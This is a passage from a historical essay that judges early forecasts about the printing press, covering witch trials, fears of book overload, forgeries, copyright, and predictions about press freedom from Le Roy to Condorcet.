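| Member of the Hanseatic League of trading cities | 82% lower |

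In a typical year, only about one city in a thousand held its first witch trial, so even large changes in the odds made a small difference in any single year. A 30 percent increase raises the rate to 1.3 in a thousand. The sociologists call the link with the book modest.

They also found that trials in nearby cities made a city's first trial more likely. Local officials seem to have watched their neighbours before they acted. Unusual temperature or rainfall made no difference in these cities, which counts against the older theory that people hunted witches after bad harvests.

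The evidence about neighbours is more convincing than the evidence about the book. The number of recent *Malleus* editions was the same for every city in any given year, so anything else that rose and fell across the Empire at the same time could produce the same pattern. A better test is whether cities close to the place of printing were quicker to hold trials, and the sociologists found no sign that they were. They reply that books travel, and the more than eight hundred surviving copies of the *Malleus* show that this one did. But they still lack the comparison that would best separate the book's influence from other changes across the Empire at the time.

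Printers may also have issued the *Malleus* because people already wanted to hunt witches. The sociologists note that only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, and that three of those five held none after 1489. Local demand alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but printers also sold to other towns. The data also leave out villages and small towns, where many trials took place.

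Officials demonstrably used the *Malleus* in a few cases. Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489 while considering charges against residents, and in the early 1580s the authorities in Trier cited it to justify their trials. It is reasonable to think the book contributed to the witch trials, though the size of its effect is uncertain.

The worst persecutions came long after Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum*. Printers issued fourteen editions by 1520 and then apparently none until 1574. The mass trials began at Wiesensteig in 1562, and those at Würzburg and Bamberg ran into the early 1630s, almost 150 years after the book appeared. The sociologists think judges needed time to absorb the theory and see others apply it. The second run of editions, from 1574 to 1620, overlaps with many of the worst hunts, but by then witch-hunters could easily have been creating the demand for new editions.

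Kramer hoped that princes and their courts would adopt his methods. If that counts as a forecast, it was correct, but most of the trials took place long after his death. No known writer of the 1480s warned that printing would help to spread witch-hunting. The censors were looking for heresy, which Kramer was offering to stamp out, and not for that sort of danger. His book carried an approval from theologians at Cologne, the university whose censorship Sixtus IV had praised in 1479, although some historians think part of the approval was forged.

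### Why the smaller effects were easier to foresee

Someone who had watched a press at work for an afternoon could have predicted its direct effects: more and cheaper books, less work for scribes, and the same misprint in every copy. Bussi, Perotti and Filippo each worked out part of this within twenty years of the Gutenberg Bible, and they needed to know very little about politics or religion to do so.

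To predict the Reformation, an observer in 1490 would have needed facts that did not exist yet. Luther was a small boy, and nobody knew that he would write gripping German, that his prince would protect him, or that his opponents would be reluctant to reply in German. Events also depended on how people reacted to one another. Printers copied whatever had sold in the next town, and judges started witch trials after seeing neighbouring judges do so. A small early difference, such as the death of a printer in 1515, could therefore change what a whole town read.

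Past experience was misleading too. By 1517 printing had been in use in Europe for more than sixty years, and the Church was still united apart from the Hussites, whose revolt was older than the press. A sensible forecaster would have concluded from that record that the danger was small. In 1520 the same forecaster could have added that the *Malleus* had been on sale for more than thirty years without setting off mass trials on the scale that came later.

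The churchmen who expected printing to make worship uniform were also right that a press produces identical copies. They assumed that bishops would go on choosing which texts to print, and for missals the bishops mostly did. But printers could just as easily make identical copies of an attack on the bishops, and those sold better.

A good forecaster in 1500 could still have made a more modest prediction, that the next popular preacher to defy Rome would win followers in far more places than Hus had, and much faster. Hus was well known in Germany, and anyone could see that pamphlets were cheap and that printers would reprint whatever sold.

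## The fear of too many books and unreliable texts, 1500 to 1710

In 1508, Erasmus of Rotterdam, the most famous scholar in northern Europe, was one of the printing trade's warmest admirers. By 1525, in the middle of the pamphlet war over Luther, he had turned against most printers.

In 1508 Erasmus was in Venice, where Aldus Manutius was printing an enlarged edition of his *Adages*, a collection of ancient proverbs with commentary. Aldus's trademark, a dolphin curled round an anchor, represented one of the proverbs, *festina lente* ("make haste slowly"), so Erasmus used his essay on it to praise him. In that essay, *Make Haste Slowly*, he wrote that Aldus was building up "a library which has no other limits than the world itself" (translated by Margaret Mann Phillips).

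In the essay, also known by its Latin title, *Festina Lente*, Erasmus predicted that, with some divine help for Aldus, scholars would within a few years have every good surviving author in Latin, Greek, Hebrew and "Chaldean" (Aramaic), complete and correct. He was right about the direction but much too early. Printers had issued most of the major Greek authors by the mid-1530s, but scholars are still correcting the texts today.

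In 1525, while preparing another edition, he added a long attack on other printers to the same essay. He complained that the law stopped untrained men from making shoes but let anyone print Aristotle. He said some printers would rather leave six thousand mistakes in a book than pay a corrector, and that they did far more damage than a careless scribe. Perotti had argued much the same half a century before.

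Erasmus then turned to the number of books. "To what part of the world have new books not flown in swarms?" he asked. He thought that even good books did harm in such quantities, because people love novelty and would neglect the better, ancient authors. He added that the authority of councils, lawyers and theologians had already collapsed. He predicted that if this continued and power passed to a few men, Europe would come under a tyranny like that of the Turks and "all decent studies" would cease. He imagined a reader asking what this had to do with printers, and replied that their slanderous and seditious books had caused many of the evils of the time.

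New books kept appearing in large numbers, but decent scholarship did not cease, so that part of Erasmus's forecast was wrong. His prediction of tyranny is harder to judge because he had already assumed that power would pass to a few people, and tyranny follows from that almost by definition.

Erasmus also described a friend who disliked the abundance of books for a less noble reason. The friend owned a copy of the Suda, a Byzantine encyclopedia, with proverbs written in the margins, and refused to let Erasmus's secretary copy them. When Erasmus pressed him, he admitted he was afraid of making public the knowledge that had made everyone else marvel at learned men.

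### More books, or the end of learning

Later writers made two claims that are easy to confuse. One was that the number of books would keep growing, and the other was that this growth would ruin learning.

In 1545 Conrad Gessner, a physician and naturalist in Zurich, published the *Bibliotheca universalis*, a catalogue of works in Latin, Greek and Hebrew. History of Information's *Conrad Gessner Issues the First Universal Bibliography Since the Invention of Printing* puts it at about 12,000 titles, or 15,000 with a later appendix. The historian Ann Blair's *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700* (2003) quotes his preface, where he complained of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books" in his own time and called on kings, princes and scholars to act. He was just as worried about losing books, and stressed in the preface how fragile they are. Blair's *Humanism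 and Printing in the Work of Conrad Gessner* (2017) adds that he hailed printing, along with libraries, as crucial to handing learning down to the distant future. He wanted readers to be able to find their way around the books, and did not want fewer of them.

In *Religio Medici* (1643), the English physician Thomas Browne wrote that there were too many books in the world. Whiki's notes on Eisenstein describe this as a proposal for a new bonfire like the one that destroyed the library of Alexandria. That description is fair, but it leaves out that Browne wanted a council of scholars to choose a few solid authors before burning the rest. He was expressing a wish, so his remark can't be scored as a prediction.

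The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made a hedged forecast in a paper of about 1680. He feared that people would exhaust their curiosity without gaining much from it, grow disgusted with the sciences and fall back into barbarism. He thought the horrible, ever-growing mass of books might help to bring this about. He wrote that with so many authors, all of them would be in danger of being forgotten, and that writing a book might become as shameful as it had once been honourable.

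In 1685 Adrien Baillet, a French priest and librarian, warned that "the multitude of books which grows every day in a prodigious fashion" might make the coming centuries as barbarous as those after the fall of Rome. His warning was conditional. The next words, in Blair's translation, are "Unless we try to prevent this danger", which he proposed to do by separating the books worth keeping from those that could be thrown out or forgotten. He offered to help with a collection of scholars' judgments on books, which ran to nine volumes and was still only half finished.

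Anyone who expected more books was right. Bibliographers know of about 28,500 editions from before 1501, and the catalogue Becker and colleagues used to study censorship lists some 710,000 from before 1651. A scholar reading one book a day could have finished Gessner's 12,000 titles in 33 years. At that pace, the 710,000 editions would take more than 1,900 years, though many are reprints. Private libraries also grew. According to Blair, a typical French royal magistrate in the late fifteenth century owned about sixty books. Montaigne had around a thousand a century later, which was exceptional, and Montesquieu had more than three thousand in the early eighteenth century. The growth in books was easy to forecast because it continued a trend everyone could see.

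The collapse did not come. Newton published his *Principia* two years after Baillet's warning.

### A complaint older than print

Complaints about too many books are much older than the press. In *Too Much to Know*, Blair (2011) finds them among scholars in antiquity and the Middle Ages. The Roman philosopher Seneca mocked people who collected more books than they could read, and advised sticking to a few well-tried authors. In 1255 the Dominican friar Vincent of Beauvais complained of "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory". His solution was a four-volume compendium of extracts from everything he had been able to read.

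Vincent felt overwhelmed when scribes still copied every book by hand, so the feeling is weak evidence of how many books there are. People seem to feel this way when they have access to more books than they have time to read, which happens once a library holds more than a few hundred volumes. People now make the same complaint about text written by AI. Blair argues that printing spread the problem to many more readers, which is a real change but a smaller one than Baillet's comparison with the fall of Rome suggests.

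The complaint's long history should also have made Baillet's readers suspicious. By 1685, scholars had been overwhelmed by books for at least four centuries and learning had survived, though they had spent that time inventing ways to cope.

### Indexes, slips and scissors

The alphabetical index, like Vincent's compendium, dates from the thirteenth century. Printing made indexes more useful because every copy of an edition had the same page numbers, and readers soon expected them. Printers advertised a "most complete" index on title pages, sometimes for books that had no index because they had run into trouble producing it.

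Erasmus sorted the proverbs in his 1508 *Adages* under 257 headings, but the headings were in no useful order, so anyone looking for sayings about ingratitude had to scan the whole list. One owner numbered the headings as they stood, then wrote them out again in alphabetical order with the number beside each. The owner could then quickly find a heading alphabetically and use its number to locate it in the printed list. The Basel edition of 1515 included a printed aid that did the same job, though Blair thinks it was clumsier than the homemade one.

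Gessner explained in 1548 how to make an index efficiently. The indexer wrote the entries on slips of paper and arranged them in order, tucking them under a string or fixing them with a little paste so that he could still move them to make room for new entries. When the order was final, he pasted them down permanently. In a notebook, he would have had to guess how much room to leave under each letter and recopy the index if he guessed wrong.

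Gessner also advised cutting passages out of printed books instead of copying them by hand. He warned that this took two copies of the book, presumably because cutting a passage from one side of a leaf ruins the text on the back. He seems to have followed his own advice. In his working copy of the *Bibliotheca universalis*, two pieces of printed text were removed from their original sheets and pasted in a bottom margin, where they appear in the published version. He also cut up his letters to file the parts by subject, and had to explain to a correspondent that he could not go back to a letter to answer it again.

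One way readers managed the flood of books was to cut and paste from them. The Italian polymath Girolamo Cardano was so pleased with this method that he listed it in the index of one of his books. He claimed it could do in three days what might take a year of copying. Blair suggests that cheap printing, and the heaps of unsold copies it left in printers' and authors' houses, made it affordable to cut up books. Few people would have done this to a manuscript that had taken someone months of work.

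### Dictionaries, notes and reviews

Readers could also buy reference books compiled from other people's reading. Ambrogio Calepino's Latin dictionary of 1503 went through about 150 more editions by 1785. Theodor Zwinger's *Theatrum vitae humanae*, a collection of examples of human behaviour, began in 1565 with 1,400 large pages and was five times as long by 1604. These books were meant to help readers cope with the number of books, but they also added to the number of pages in print.

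Learned people bought these books and were ashamed of it. Gabriel Naudé, a French librarian who recommended them, told a story about a respected scholar who owned fifty dictionaries. In front of a friend, the scholar copied out more than a page on a difficult word and remarked that readers would think it had taken him two days. Others thought such shortcuts were destroying scholarship. A late seventeenth-century critic, quoted in Blair's book and then in Christianity Today (2011), called the spread of dictionaries and compilations a "sure mark of ignorance". Those critics believed the decline had begun around 1600, a period of supposed decline that would include the work of Kepler, Galileo and Newton.

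Writers began publishing manuals on note-taking. The Jesuit Francesco Sacchini advised copying every good passage twice, once in the order of reading and once under a subject heading. In 1689 Vincent Placcius, a professor in Hamburg, described a cabinet in which he hung slips of paper on hooks labelled by topic, so that he could see all his notes at once and move them when he changed his mind. Leibniz reportedly had one built. The cabinet was too expensive and too much trouble for most people. Newton used a simpler method, turning down the corners of pages in his books.

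Two journals that first appeared in 1665 helped readers keep up with new work. The *Journal des sçavans*, in Paris, mostly summarised new books. The *Philosophical Transactions*, in London, mostly carried reports of experiments and observations, with some notices of books. Delbourgo (2011), reviewing Blair's *Too Much to Know*, calls the book review a late seventeenth-century invention for knowing about a book without reading it. The Swiss physiologist Albrecht von Haller later claimed to have written 9,000 reviews in 31 years, or about 24 a month.

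Leibniz thought these tools did not go nearly far enough. In his *Discours touchant la methode de la certitude et l'art d'inventer*, he compared human knowledge to a big shop with no order or inventory, whose owners are poor in the midst of abundance because they do not know what they have. He proposed an alphabetical index listing who had written about each subject, and a systematic index, which he preferred, recording who had asserted, defended or refuted each claim. He complained that lawyers had plenty of indexes and hardly needed them, while doctors, who depended on one another's observations, had very few.

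In the same essay, Leibniz made a forecast that conflicts with his fear of 1680. He wrote that sciences get shorter as they grow, because each new truth makes it easier to see the general rule behind the others. In time, a fat volume by an earlier author might shrink to two or three general statements. He was right about the direction in mathematics and physics, where a student can now learn in a term what once filled many books. But the number of books kept rising, so he was wrong if he expected shorter sciences to limit it.

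### Aldus and the forgers of Lyon

A reader who had found the right book still could not be sure that its text was reliable. This problem could be serious even for Aldus Manutius, the printer Erasmus trusted most.

In April 1501 Aldus issued Virgil in a pocket-sized format, in a new slanting type now called italic. More classics followed, in editions of 1,500 to 3,000 copies when 300 or 400 was normal. *Commentary on Aldus Manutius's Warning against the Printers of Lyon (1503)* (Kostylo, 2008) describes how printers in Lyon began to copy them almost at once. Aldus already had monopolies on his type from the Venetian government and the pope, but neither stopped the copying. So in March 1503 he published a large sheet warning his customers that the forgeries had a certain Frenchness about the letters and that their paper smelled odd. He also listed their printing errors.

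The forgers read the list, corrected the errors, and carried on selling improved forgeries.

Printers in Florence also copied Aldus's trademark. The preface to a 1518 edition of Livy advised readers to check the dolphin, whose head pointed left in the fakes and right in the genuine books. Kostylo attributes this advice to Aldus, but he had died in 1515, so someone else at the firm must have written it or reused an older text of his.

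Historians have drawn opposite lessons from cases like this. In her case for fixity, Eisenstein argues that hand-copied texts were always liable to get worse, since each copyist added mistakes to those of the last. In her view, printing let scholars stop the decay and then reverse it by agreeing on a text, finding its errors, telling readers everywhere about them, and replacing the old edition with a corrected one.

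In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), Adrian Johns disputed the claim that the press itself made texts fixed and reliable. Early modern readers knew that a book might be pirated, altered or falsely labelled, and they often had no way to tell. Johns argued that people came to trust print because others had worked to make it trustworthy. In London the Stationers' Company, the guild of the book trade, kept a register of who owned which title and searched printing houses for unauthorised copies. The Royal Society, the scientific academy founded in 1660, kept its own register of discoveries and chose its own printers. On this view, guilds and societies achieved fixity slowly and only in part.

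Eisenstein and Johns debated this in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. Eisenstein's main reply was that early printed books look unreliable beside modern ones, but Johns should have compared them with manuscripts. In the opening chapter of *The Printing Revolution*, she had already warned against assuming that fifteenth-century editions were as standardized as modern ones. She added that early print was still "sufficiently uniform to permit us to measure its diversity". Historians can work out an average edition for the 1480s, but the idea hardly makes sense for the 1430s, before printing.

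Aldus's warning partly supports both Eisenstein and Johns. He could list the forgers' errors only because every copy of a forged edition had roughly the same ones, which was not true of manuscripts. The forgers then used his list to make their text more accurate, and they profited from the corrections. But a customer in Paris had to take Aldus's word for which readings were correct, and once the forgers had made their corrections, the customer had little except the smell of the paper to identify a forgery. Eisenstein is persuasive about whether copies matched, and Johns about whether readers had good reason to believe them. Printers sometimes corrected a page halfway through a run, so copies matched only roughly. Printing achieved that within a few years, but it took much longer for readers to have good reason to trust what the copies said.

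### Privileges and the Statute of Anne

The main legal protection against copying was the privilege. Venice began granting privileges for individual titles regularly in the 1490s and had issued at least 254 by 1526. Kostylo explains them as a way to bring back scarcity after rival editions of the same books had ruined many printers.

Privileges covered only a small fraction of books and were hard to enforce. The Venetian government kept no proper record of those it had granted. In 1498, two years after Aldus received a monopoly on his Greek type, the government gave another firm a ten-year right to print with a "new invention" that closely imitated it. Courts were also lenient. In 1590 the authorities threatened a musician with exile and a payment of 100 ducats for selling music without a licence, but two years later they settled for 10. In 1540 printers in Strasbourg forged an imperial privilege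 because having one made a book look respectable.

The system did offer some protection within the territory of whoever ran it. Aldus sued a member of the Giunti family of printers in 1507, and a court eventually banished him. The firm seems to have kept away from Aldus's titles after that, but anyone outside Venice could still reprint them. Luther's pamphlets had spread across Germany because nobody owned them, but even he objected in 1525, when a workman stole part of one of his manuscripts and had it printed in Nuremberg. He complained to the city council without success and compared the printers to highwaymen in his next preface.

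In England the Stationers' Company had done much of the policing, with the help of the licensing laws. Parliament let the last of those laws lapse in 1695, and the London booksellers lost their best means of stopping rivals. Their lobbying for a replacement led to the Statute of Anne, which came into force in April 1710.

The statute gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the rights from the author, the sole right to print it for 14 years. An author still alive at the end of that term could have another 14. Owners of books already in print got 21 years. Anyone who copied a protected book had to give up the copies and pay a penny for every sheet. The owner had to enter the title in the Stationers' register to claim these penalties, so the new law kept the guild's old system of records in use.

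This settled who could copy a book in Great Britain, and for how long, better than any privilege had. But Dublin printers could still legally reprint London books, because the law did not apply in Ireland, and London booksellers kept claiming perpetual ownership of old titles until the House of Lords ruled against them in 1774. The statute also did not require a text to be accurate, although it gave one identifiable person a reason to care about accuracy. Its full title begins "An Act for the Encouragement of Learning". Parliament meant to do this by getting people to write more books, so twenty-five years after Baillet, British legislators evidently did not think a surplus of books was the danger.

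### Did the warnings prevent the collapse?

Baillet warned that barbarism might come unless people tried to sort the good books from the bad. They did try, so his forecast was never tested. The blunter version that people remember, that too many books will bring barbarism, is wrong. Leibniz feared in 1680 that all writers of his time would be forgotten. Most have been, but not all, since people still read Leibniz. He also feared that writing a book would become a disgrace, and it did not.

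If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can always say that the warning prevented it. To believe that, we would need some reason to think that the warning changed what people did, and that the disaster would have happened without that change.

There is little evidence that the warnings led to the remedies. Indexes were about three hundred years old when Gessner complained, and Calepino's dictionary had been on sale for more than forty. The learned journals were twenty years old when Baillet wrote. Printers added indexes because customers were tired of hunting through long books. Gessner has the best claim to have helped, but he helped by compiling a catalogue, not by writing its alarming preface. Baillet's warning was partly an advertisement for his own collection, with which, Blair remarks, he claimed to have warded off barbarity.

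The ducal library at Wolfenbüttel, in northern Germany, gives a small hint of what would have happened without the tools. Leibniz took charge of it in 1691 and found that its indexes did not work. He explained in his *Memorandum to Dukes Rudolph Augustus and Anton Ulrich* of 1695 that the author index gave only a string of numbers after each name, so to find one book by a prolific writer, someone had to look up every number in the main catalogue. There was no subject index, and nobody could tell at a glance whether the library owned a particular book or which books it had bought twice.

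The harm was wasted time and money. Leibniz reported that professors and students at the dukes' academy still made excellent use of the library. This is only one rich library, and its users also had dictionaries and journals, so it can't settle the matter. But it suggests that without good tools, learning would have become slower and more wasteful, a much less severe outcome than the fall of Rome.

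Leibniz asked the dukes for money to buy more books. He also told them, correctly, that "the glut of books throughout the world" would eventually force libraries to describe their holdings properly.

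## Predictions about knowledge and political liberty, 1575 to 1795

By 1575 Europeans had lived with printing for about 125 years. They had seen the Reformation, the pamphlet wars and the pope's lists of banned books, which Bussi and Filippo could not have known about. Writers began to ask whether print would make knowledge permanent and change how kings ruled. Modern authors like to quote seven of these writers, from Louis Le Roy to the Marquis de Condorcet. In their best-known remarks, three of the seven, Bacon, Hobbes and Marvell, were judging what print had already done, although modern authors treat all seven as prophets.

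### Le Roy expects a fall

Louis Le Roy was a poor French scholar who translated Plato and Aristotle. In 1575, during France's wars of religion, he published a history of the world's civilisations. He ranked printing and the mariner's compass highest among modern inventions. He would have put guns third, but they seemed to him "invented rather for the ruin than for the utility of the human race".

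According to Bury's *The Idea of Progress*, Le Roy reasoned that every great civilisation had risen, reached perfection and then decayed. Modern Europe now equalled the best of them, so past experience suggested that it would decay too. Le Roy imagined strange peoples overrunning Europe and burning its libraries, along with wars, heresies, famines and floods. But he then wrote that events depended on Providence, which might spare the modern age, so people should preserve what they knew and add to it. Bury calls this conclusion "lame enough". A 1967 review in the New York Review of Books of Werner Gundersheimer's study of Le Roy repeats a kinder label, "pessimistic optimist".

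Le Roy's forecast of collapse was wrong. No invaders destroyed Europe's learning, and the wars he foresaw were already going on around him. He extrapolated from a few civilisations, none of which had printed books on Europe's scale. Although he had put printing at the top of his list, he did not allow for how it would help books survive. An army could still burn a library, but by then many of its books existed in hundreds of copies elsewhere.

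### Bacon's three inventions

In 1620 the English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon wrote in his *Novum Organum* that printing, gunpowder and the compass had "changed the whole face and state of things throughout the world". He added that no empire, sect or star seemed to have had more power over human affairs, with "star" referring to astrological influence, which he believed in. In all five English translations on the quotations website WIST, Bacon is describing changes that had already happened, so his remark is not a prediction and gets no verdict.

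Bury notes that Girolamo Cardano had picked out the same three inventions before Bacon did. Jean Bodin, a French political writer, had claimed in 1566 that printing alone could match anything the ancients achieved. Bacon's version became the famous one, and Eisenstein's first account of the subject, *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, opens with it. Yet Bacon credited printing only with changing "letters", meaning literature and learning. He did not mention the Reformation in that passage, though he was writing a century after Luther's theses.

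A little earlier in the *Novum Organum*, Bacon did make a forecast from printing. He argued that nothing about the press was especially hard to think of, yet people had missed it for centuries, so many other useful inventions probably remained to be found. He was right, though the forecast was easier to get right because he named no invention and set no date. His argument was sounder than Le Roy's because it drew on how people had made earlier discoveries.

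### Who wrote *Macaria*?

The clearest political forecast comes from Plattes's *A Description of the Famous Kingdome of Macaria*, a short pamphlet addressed to the English Parliament in October 1641. A traveller tells a scholar about Macaria, an imaginary kingdom where everyone is rich, healthy and well governed. The scholar worries that many clergymen expect no such reform before the Day of Judgement. The traveller answers with Scripture and then adds a natural cause. He says printing will spread knowledge until the common people know their rights and "will not be governed by way of oppression", and little by little all kingdoms will become like Macaria.

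The pamphlet gave no author's name. Scholars long credited Samuel Hartlib, a Polish-born promoter of science who lived in London, but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hartlib, Samuel* (2022) says that his colleague Gabriel Plattes drafted it or perhaps wrote all of it. The historian Charles Webster made the case for Plattes in the 1970s. The contents fit Plattes well, since he wrote about farming and, according to the Museum of the History of Science, wanted a college for agricultural inventions. In the pamphlet, the traveller carries a book on farming that he means to show Parliament, and Macaria has a "college of experience" that rewards useful experiments. Plattes is very likely the main author, though Hartlib may have had a hand in it. Although Plattes predicted plenty, an acquaintance reported that he fell dead in the street for want of food.

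Plattes's ideal kingdom, Macaria, was not especially free. A clergyman who published a new opinion to the common people would be put to death, though he could first argue for it before the annual Great Council. In *The printing explosion 1640-1660*, Hill quotes the sentence about oppression but omits its ending, in which every kingdom comes to resemble Macaria, and this makes Plattes sound more like a modern liberal than he was.

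### Newspapers and the flood of 1642

Plattes's forecast was tested unusually quickly. Newspapers already existed on the Continent, where Johann Carolus of Strasbourg, who sold handwritten newsletters, began printing them in 1605 because copying took too long. But English governments had kept domestic politics out of printed news. The first English newspaper to report on Parliament came out in November 1641, about a month after *Macaria*.

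George Thomason, a London bookseller, tried to collect everything the presses now produced.

| Year | Pamphlets Thomason kept | Newspaper issues he kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1640 | 22 | none |
| 1642 | 1,966 | 167 |
| 1645 | about 700 | 722 |

He only began collecting seriously late in 1640, so the first row makes the jump look bigger than it was, though it was still enormous. By 1661 he had almost 15,000 pamphlets and more than 7,000 newspaper issues.

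The press itself had not changed. "The Art of Printing", which Plattes had credited, had been in England for 165 years. But until 1641 the royal court of Star Chamber had controlled the trade closely. Liberty Fund's *Milton and Freedom of Speech* describes its rules, which allowed only four typefounders and let officials search printers' shops. They also required the printers' guild to keep its workmen employed, so that the workmen would not print secretly "in corners". Parliament abolished the court that summer, as the country moved towards civil war. Printers therefore had much less to fear at a time when readers suddenly had much more to argue about.

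The flood of print did widen political argument. Hill notes that even the Koran appeared in English "in the freedom of 1649". The sociologist David Zaret has argued that printing turned petitions from respectful requests to a ruler into a way to win over the public as well. The Levellers, a movement that wanted religious toleration and a much wider vote, printed petitions and pamphlets telling ordinary people about their rights. This was very close to what Plattes had predicted. Low literacy limited their readership, since only about 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women in England could sign their names, but people also read pamphlets aloud.

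Governments learned the same techniques. Parliament printed its list of grievances against Charles I in December 1641. The king took presses with him when he left London, and from 1643 his side ran a weekly newspaper in Oxford. Jason Peacey's *Politicians and Pamphleteers* (2004) shows how often politicians commissioned or steered pamphlets that looked independent. In France, Cardinal Richelieu had backed a weekly *Gazette* since 1631, and Louis XIII wrote some of its reports himself. Handwritten newsletters also reached many readers in England, so print was not solely responsible for informing or misleading them.

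The authorities also reimposed control. In June 1643 Parliament issued its own licensing order. The text, reproduced by Fordham University, authorised officials to search for unlicensed presses, seize them and have them defaced. The army's leaders crushed the Levellers in 1649. In 1655 Oliver Cromwell's government closed every newspaper except two that supported it, and in 1662 Charles II's Parliament passed a new licensing law.

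Plattes was right that print would weaken oppression, but he overestimated how much and how soon. Print helped common people learn about their rights and demand them, but governments went on oppressing them. Plattes was wrong that all kingdoms would become like Macaria. Governor Berkeley, who feared printing in Virginia thirty years later, made nearly the same forecast, since he too expected readers to become harder to rule.

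### Milton against the licensers

John Milton published *Areopagitica*, his attack on Parliament's licensing order, without a licence in November 1644. He wrote it as advocacy, to change Parliament's mind, but parts of his case depend on forecasts. Liberty Fund's *John Milton on the tyranny of government licensed printing (1644)* highlights his comparison between ideas and goods, in which he says that "truth and understanding are not such wares as to be monopolized".

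He predicted that licensing would fail to stop hostile books, and he had good evidence, because the king's newspaper was reaching London every week despite the order. His prediction was right for the war years but less accurate after 1655, when a stronger government enforced the rules. Licensing could then make regular opposition newspapers very hard to run, although some pamphlets still got through.

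Milton also warned that licensing would discourage learning. The simulations of Italian scholarship under the Index suggest that censorship did so there, but English science gives his warning little support. Newton's *Principia* was published in 1687 with a licence printed on its title page, signed by Samuel Pepys as president of the Royal Society. English censors worried much more about sermons and politics than about physics, so the damage depended on the subject.

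In his most famous line, Milton asks who ever knew truth to lose "in a free and open encounter". This is too vague to judge as a forecast, because whenever truth loses, a defender can say that the encounter was not really free. Milton himself did not want every side admitted. He refused to extend toleration to Catholicism, and in 1651 he licensed a newspaper for the new republic.

### Hobbes and Marvell

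In *Leviathan* (1651), his defence of strong government, Thomas Hobbes wrote that printing, "though ingenious, compared with the invention of letters, is no great matter". He was comparing printing with writing, and his judgement is defensible because nobody could have printed anything without writing. The remark doesn't show that he overlooked printing's influence, even though he made it after ten years of pamphlet warfare.

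The rest of *Leviathan* shows that Hobbes took books seriously. He thought the sovereign should decide who examined them before publication, and he named the reading of Greek and Roman histories as one of the most frequent causes of rebellion against kings. Those histories were far older than the press, but printers had made them cheap.

Licensing later raised the price of Hobbes's own book but did not remove it from sale. In 1668 Pepys paid 24 shillings for a second-hand *Leviathan* that had once cost 8, because the bishops would not allow a new edition. The higher price probably kept the book from many readers.

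Four years later, Andrew Marvell, a poet and member of Parliament, mocked fear of the press in *The Rehearsal transpros'd*. He was answering Samuel Parker, a clergyman who wanted the state to punish Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England, and he pretended to share Parker's horror of printing. "O Printing!" he exclaimed, "how hast thou disturb'd the Peace of Mankind!" He added that lead did more harm as type than as bullets, and claimed to miss the days when a minor official could keep all learning under lock and key.

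Marvell published the joke anonymously, in a book that was, according to its title page, printed beside Lake Geneva for the heirs of John Calvin, the Protestant reformer. His lines show how familiar the complaint that printing caused disorder had become by 1672, but he was mocking the people who made it, so the lines are neither a forecast nor a sincere complaint. The government's press surveyor tried to stop the second printing. Licensing let the king favor one side of an argument, however, and Charles II, who was annoyed with Parker, allowed it.

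### Condorcet: can print make progress permanent?

The most ambitious forecast came from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary politician. He wrote his history of human progress in 1793 and 1794, while hiding from a government he had helped bring about. He died in prison in March 1794, and the book came out in 1795.

In an extract that a modern editor titled *The Print Revolution*, Condorcet argues that cheap copies let many more people read the same argument at almost the same moment, and that these readers form a public opinion. He thinks people judge a page more coolly than a speech, which gives truth the advantage. Critics can attack a new error before it takes root, and nobody can shield old errors from discussion any longer. He concludes that no tyrant can undo this, because "a single corner of the earth" with a free press would be enough to keep truth available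 to everyone.

The last step is the strongest. Condorcet was right that governments would find it almost impossible to wipe out a widely printed idea, which answers Le Roy's fear and fits the history of censorship well. Printers in Holland supplied France with books that its kings had banned. In 1957 Boris Pasternak's novel *Doctor Zhivago*, which Soviet publishers had refused, came out in Milan, and copies later reached the Soviet Union.

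But a government can keep most people from reading an idea without wiping it out. Herzog's *Reading Wars* describes how the Soviet Union kept a registry of typewriters, with samples of their type, to trace forbidden texts, and how China now censors the internet using AI and tens of thousands of people. Condorcet thought suppression would need "a vigilance incessantly occupied", which he considered impossible. Some modern states have come fairly close by employing people to keep watch. Suppression soon followed in Condorcet's own country, where Napoleon closed 60 of the 73 political newspapers in Paris in January 1800. By 1811 only four remained.

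Condorcet's claim about error was wrong. Printing a falsehood costs no more than printing its refutation, and the two may not reach the same readers. The *Malleus Maleficarum* was an early example. A later and clearer one is *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged account of a Jewish plot to rule the world, which first appeared in Russia in 1903. In August 1921 *The Times* of London proved that the forger had copied much of it from a French satire of 1864. Publishers still went on selling the forgery in many languages, and the Nazis promoted it. Condorcet was closest to being right in the sciences, where learned journals gave specialists a reason to check one another's claims.

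His own history also weakened his argument. He wrote that the Reformation would have freed every nation from Rome if certain princes had not chosen the wrong policy. If a few princes could limit print's greatest success, print could not have made the victory of truth inevitable. Popes and bishops had praised printing while trying to control what it produced, yet he assumed that priests and kings would have suppressed it at the start if they had understood it.

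### Did another century of evidence help?

The observers of the 1470s wrote mostly about things they could see in a bookshop, such as prices and misprints, while Le Roy, Plattes and Condorcet forecast the fate of civilisations and governments. None of the three gave a date, and Plattes and Condorcet described changes so large that no reader at the time could expect to check them.

The later writers knew much more about print, which improved their accounts of its past effects. Nobody in 1470 could have written Bacon's aphorism. But their forecasts were not clearly better than the earlier ones. Perotti, Bussi and Filippo had each been right about at least the direction of some direct effect of printing. The later forecasts hold up about as well where they stay close to the process of copying. More inventions did follow, and printed texts did become hard to destroy. The forecasts were much less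 accurate about what readers and rulers would do next. Seven famous authors are too few to estimate a success rate.

The two groups also extrapolated differently. Filippo expected a change he could already see in Venice to go a little further. Le Roy had a longer record, but it came from civilisations without presses. Plattes and Condorcet extrapolated a real trend, the spread of reading and argument, to the point where oppression or error would disappear. Foxe had predicted the end of the papacy in the same way. In each case the opponents adapted. Kings started newspapers, and people who wanted to spread forgeries hired printers.

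## How long each effect of print took to appear

Plattes and Condorcet put no dates on their forecasts, and neither did most earlier writers, but historians can date many of the changes. In this table, the lag is the number of years between about 1450 and the first clear evidence of an effect. The last column gives the earliest known statement that can be read as a forecast of that effect.

| Effect | First clear evidence | Lag in years | Earliest known forecast |
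|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of presses | More than 120 cities by 1480 | 30 or less | None |
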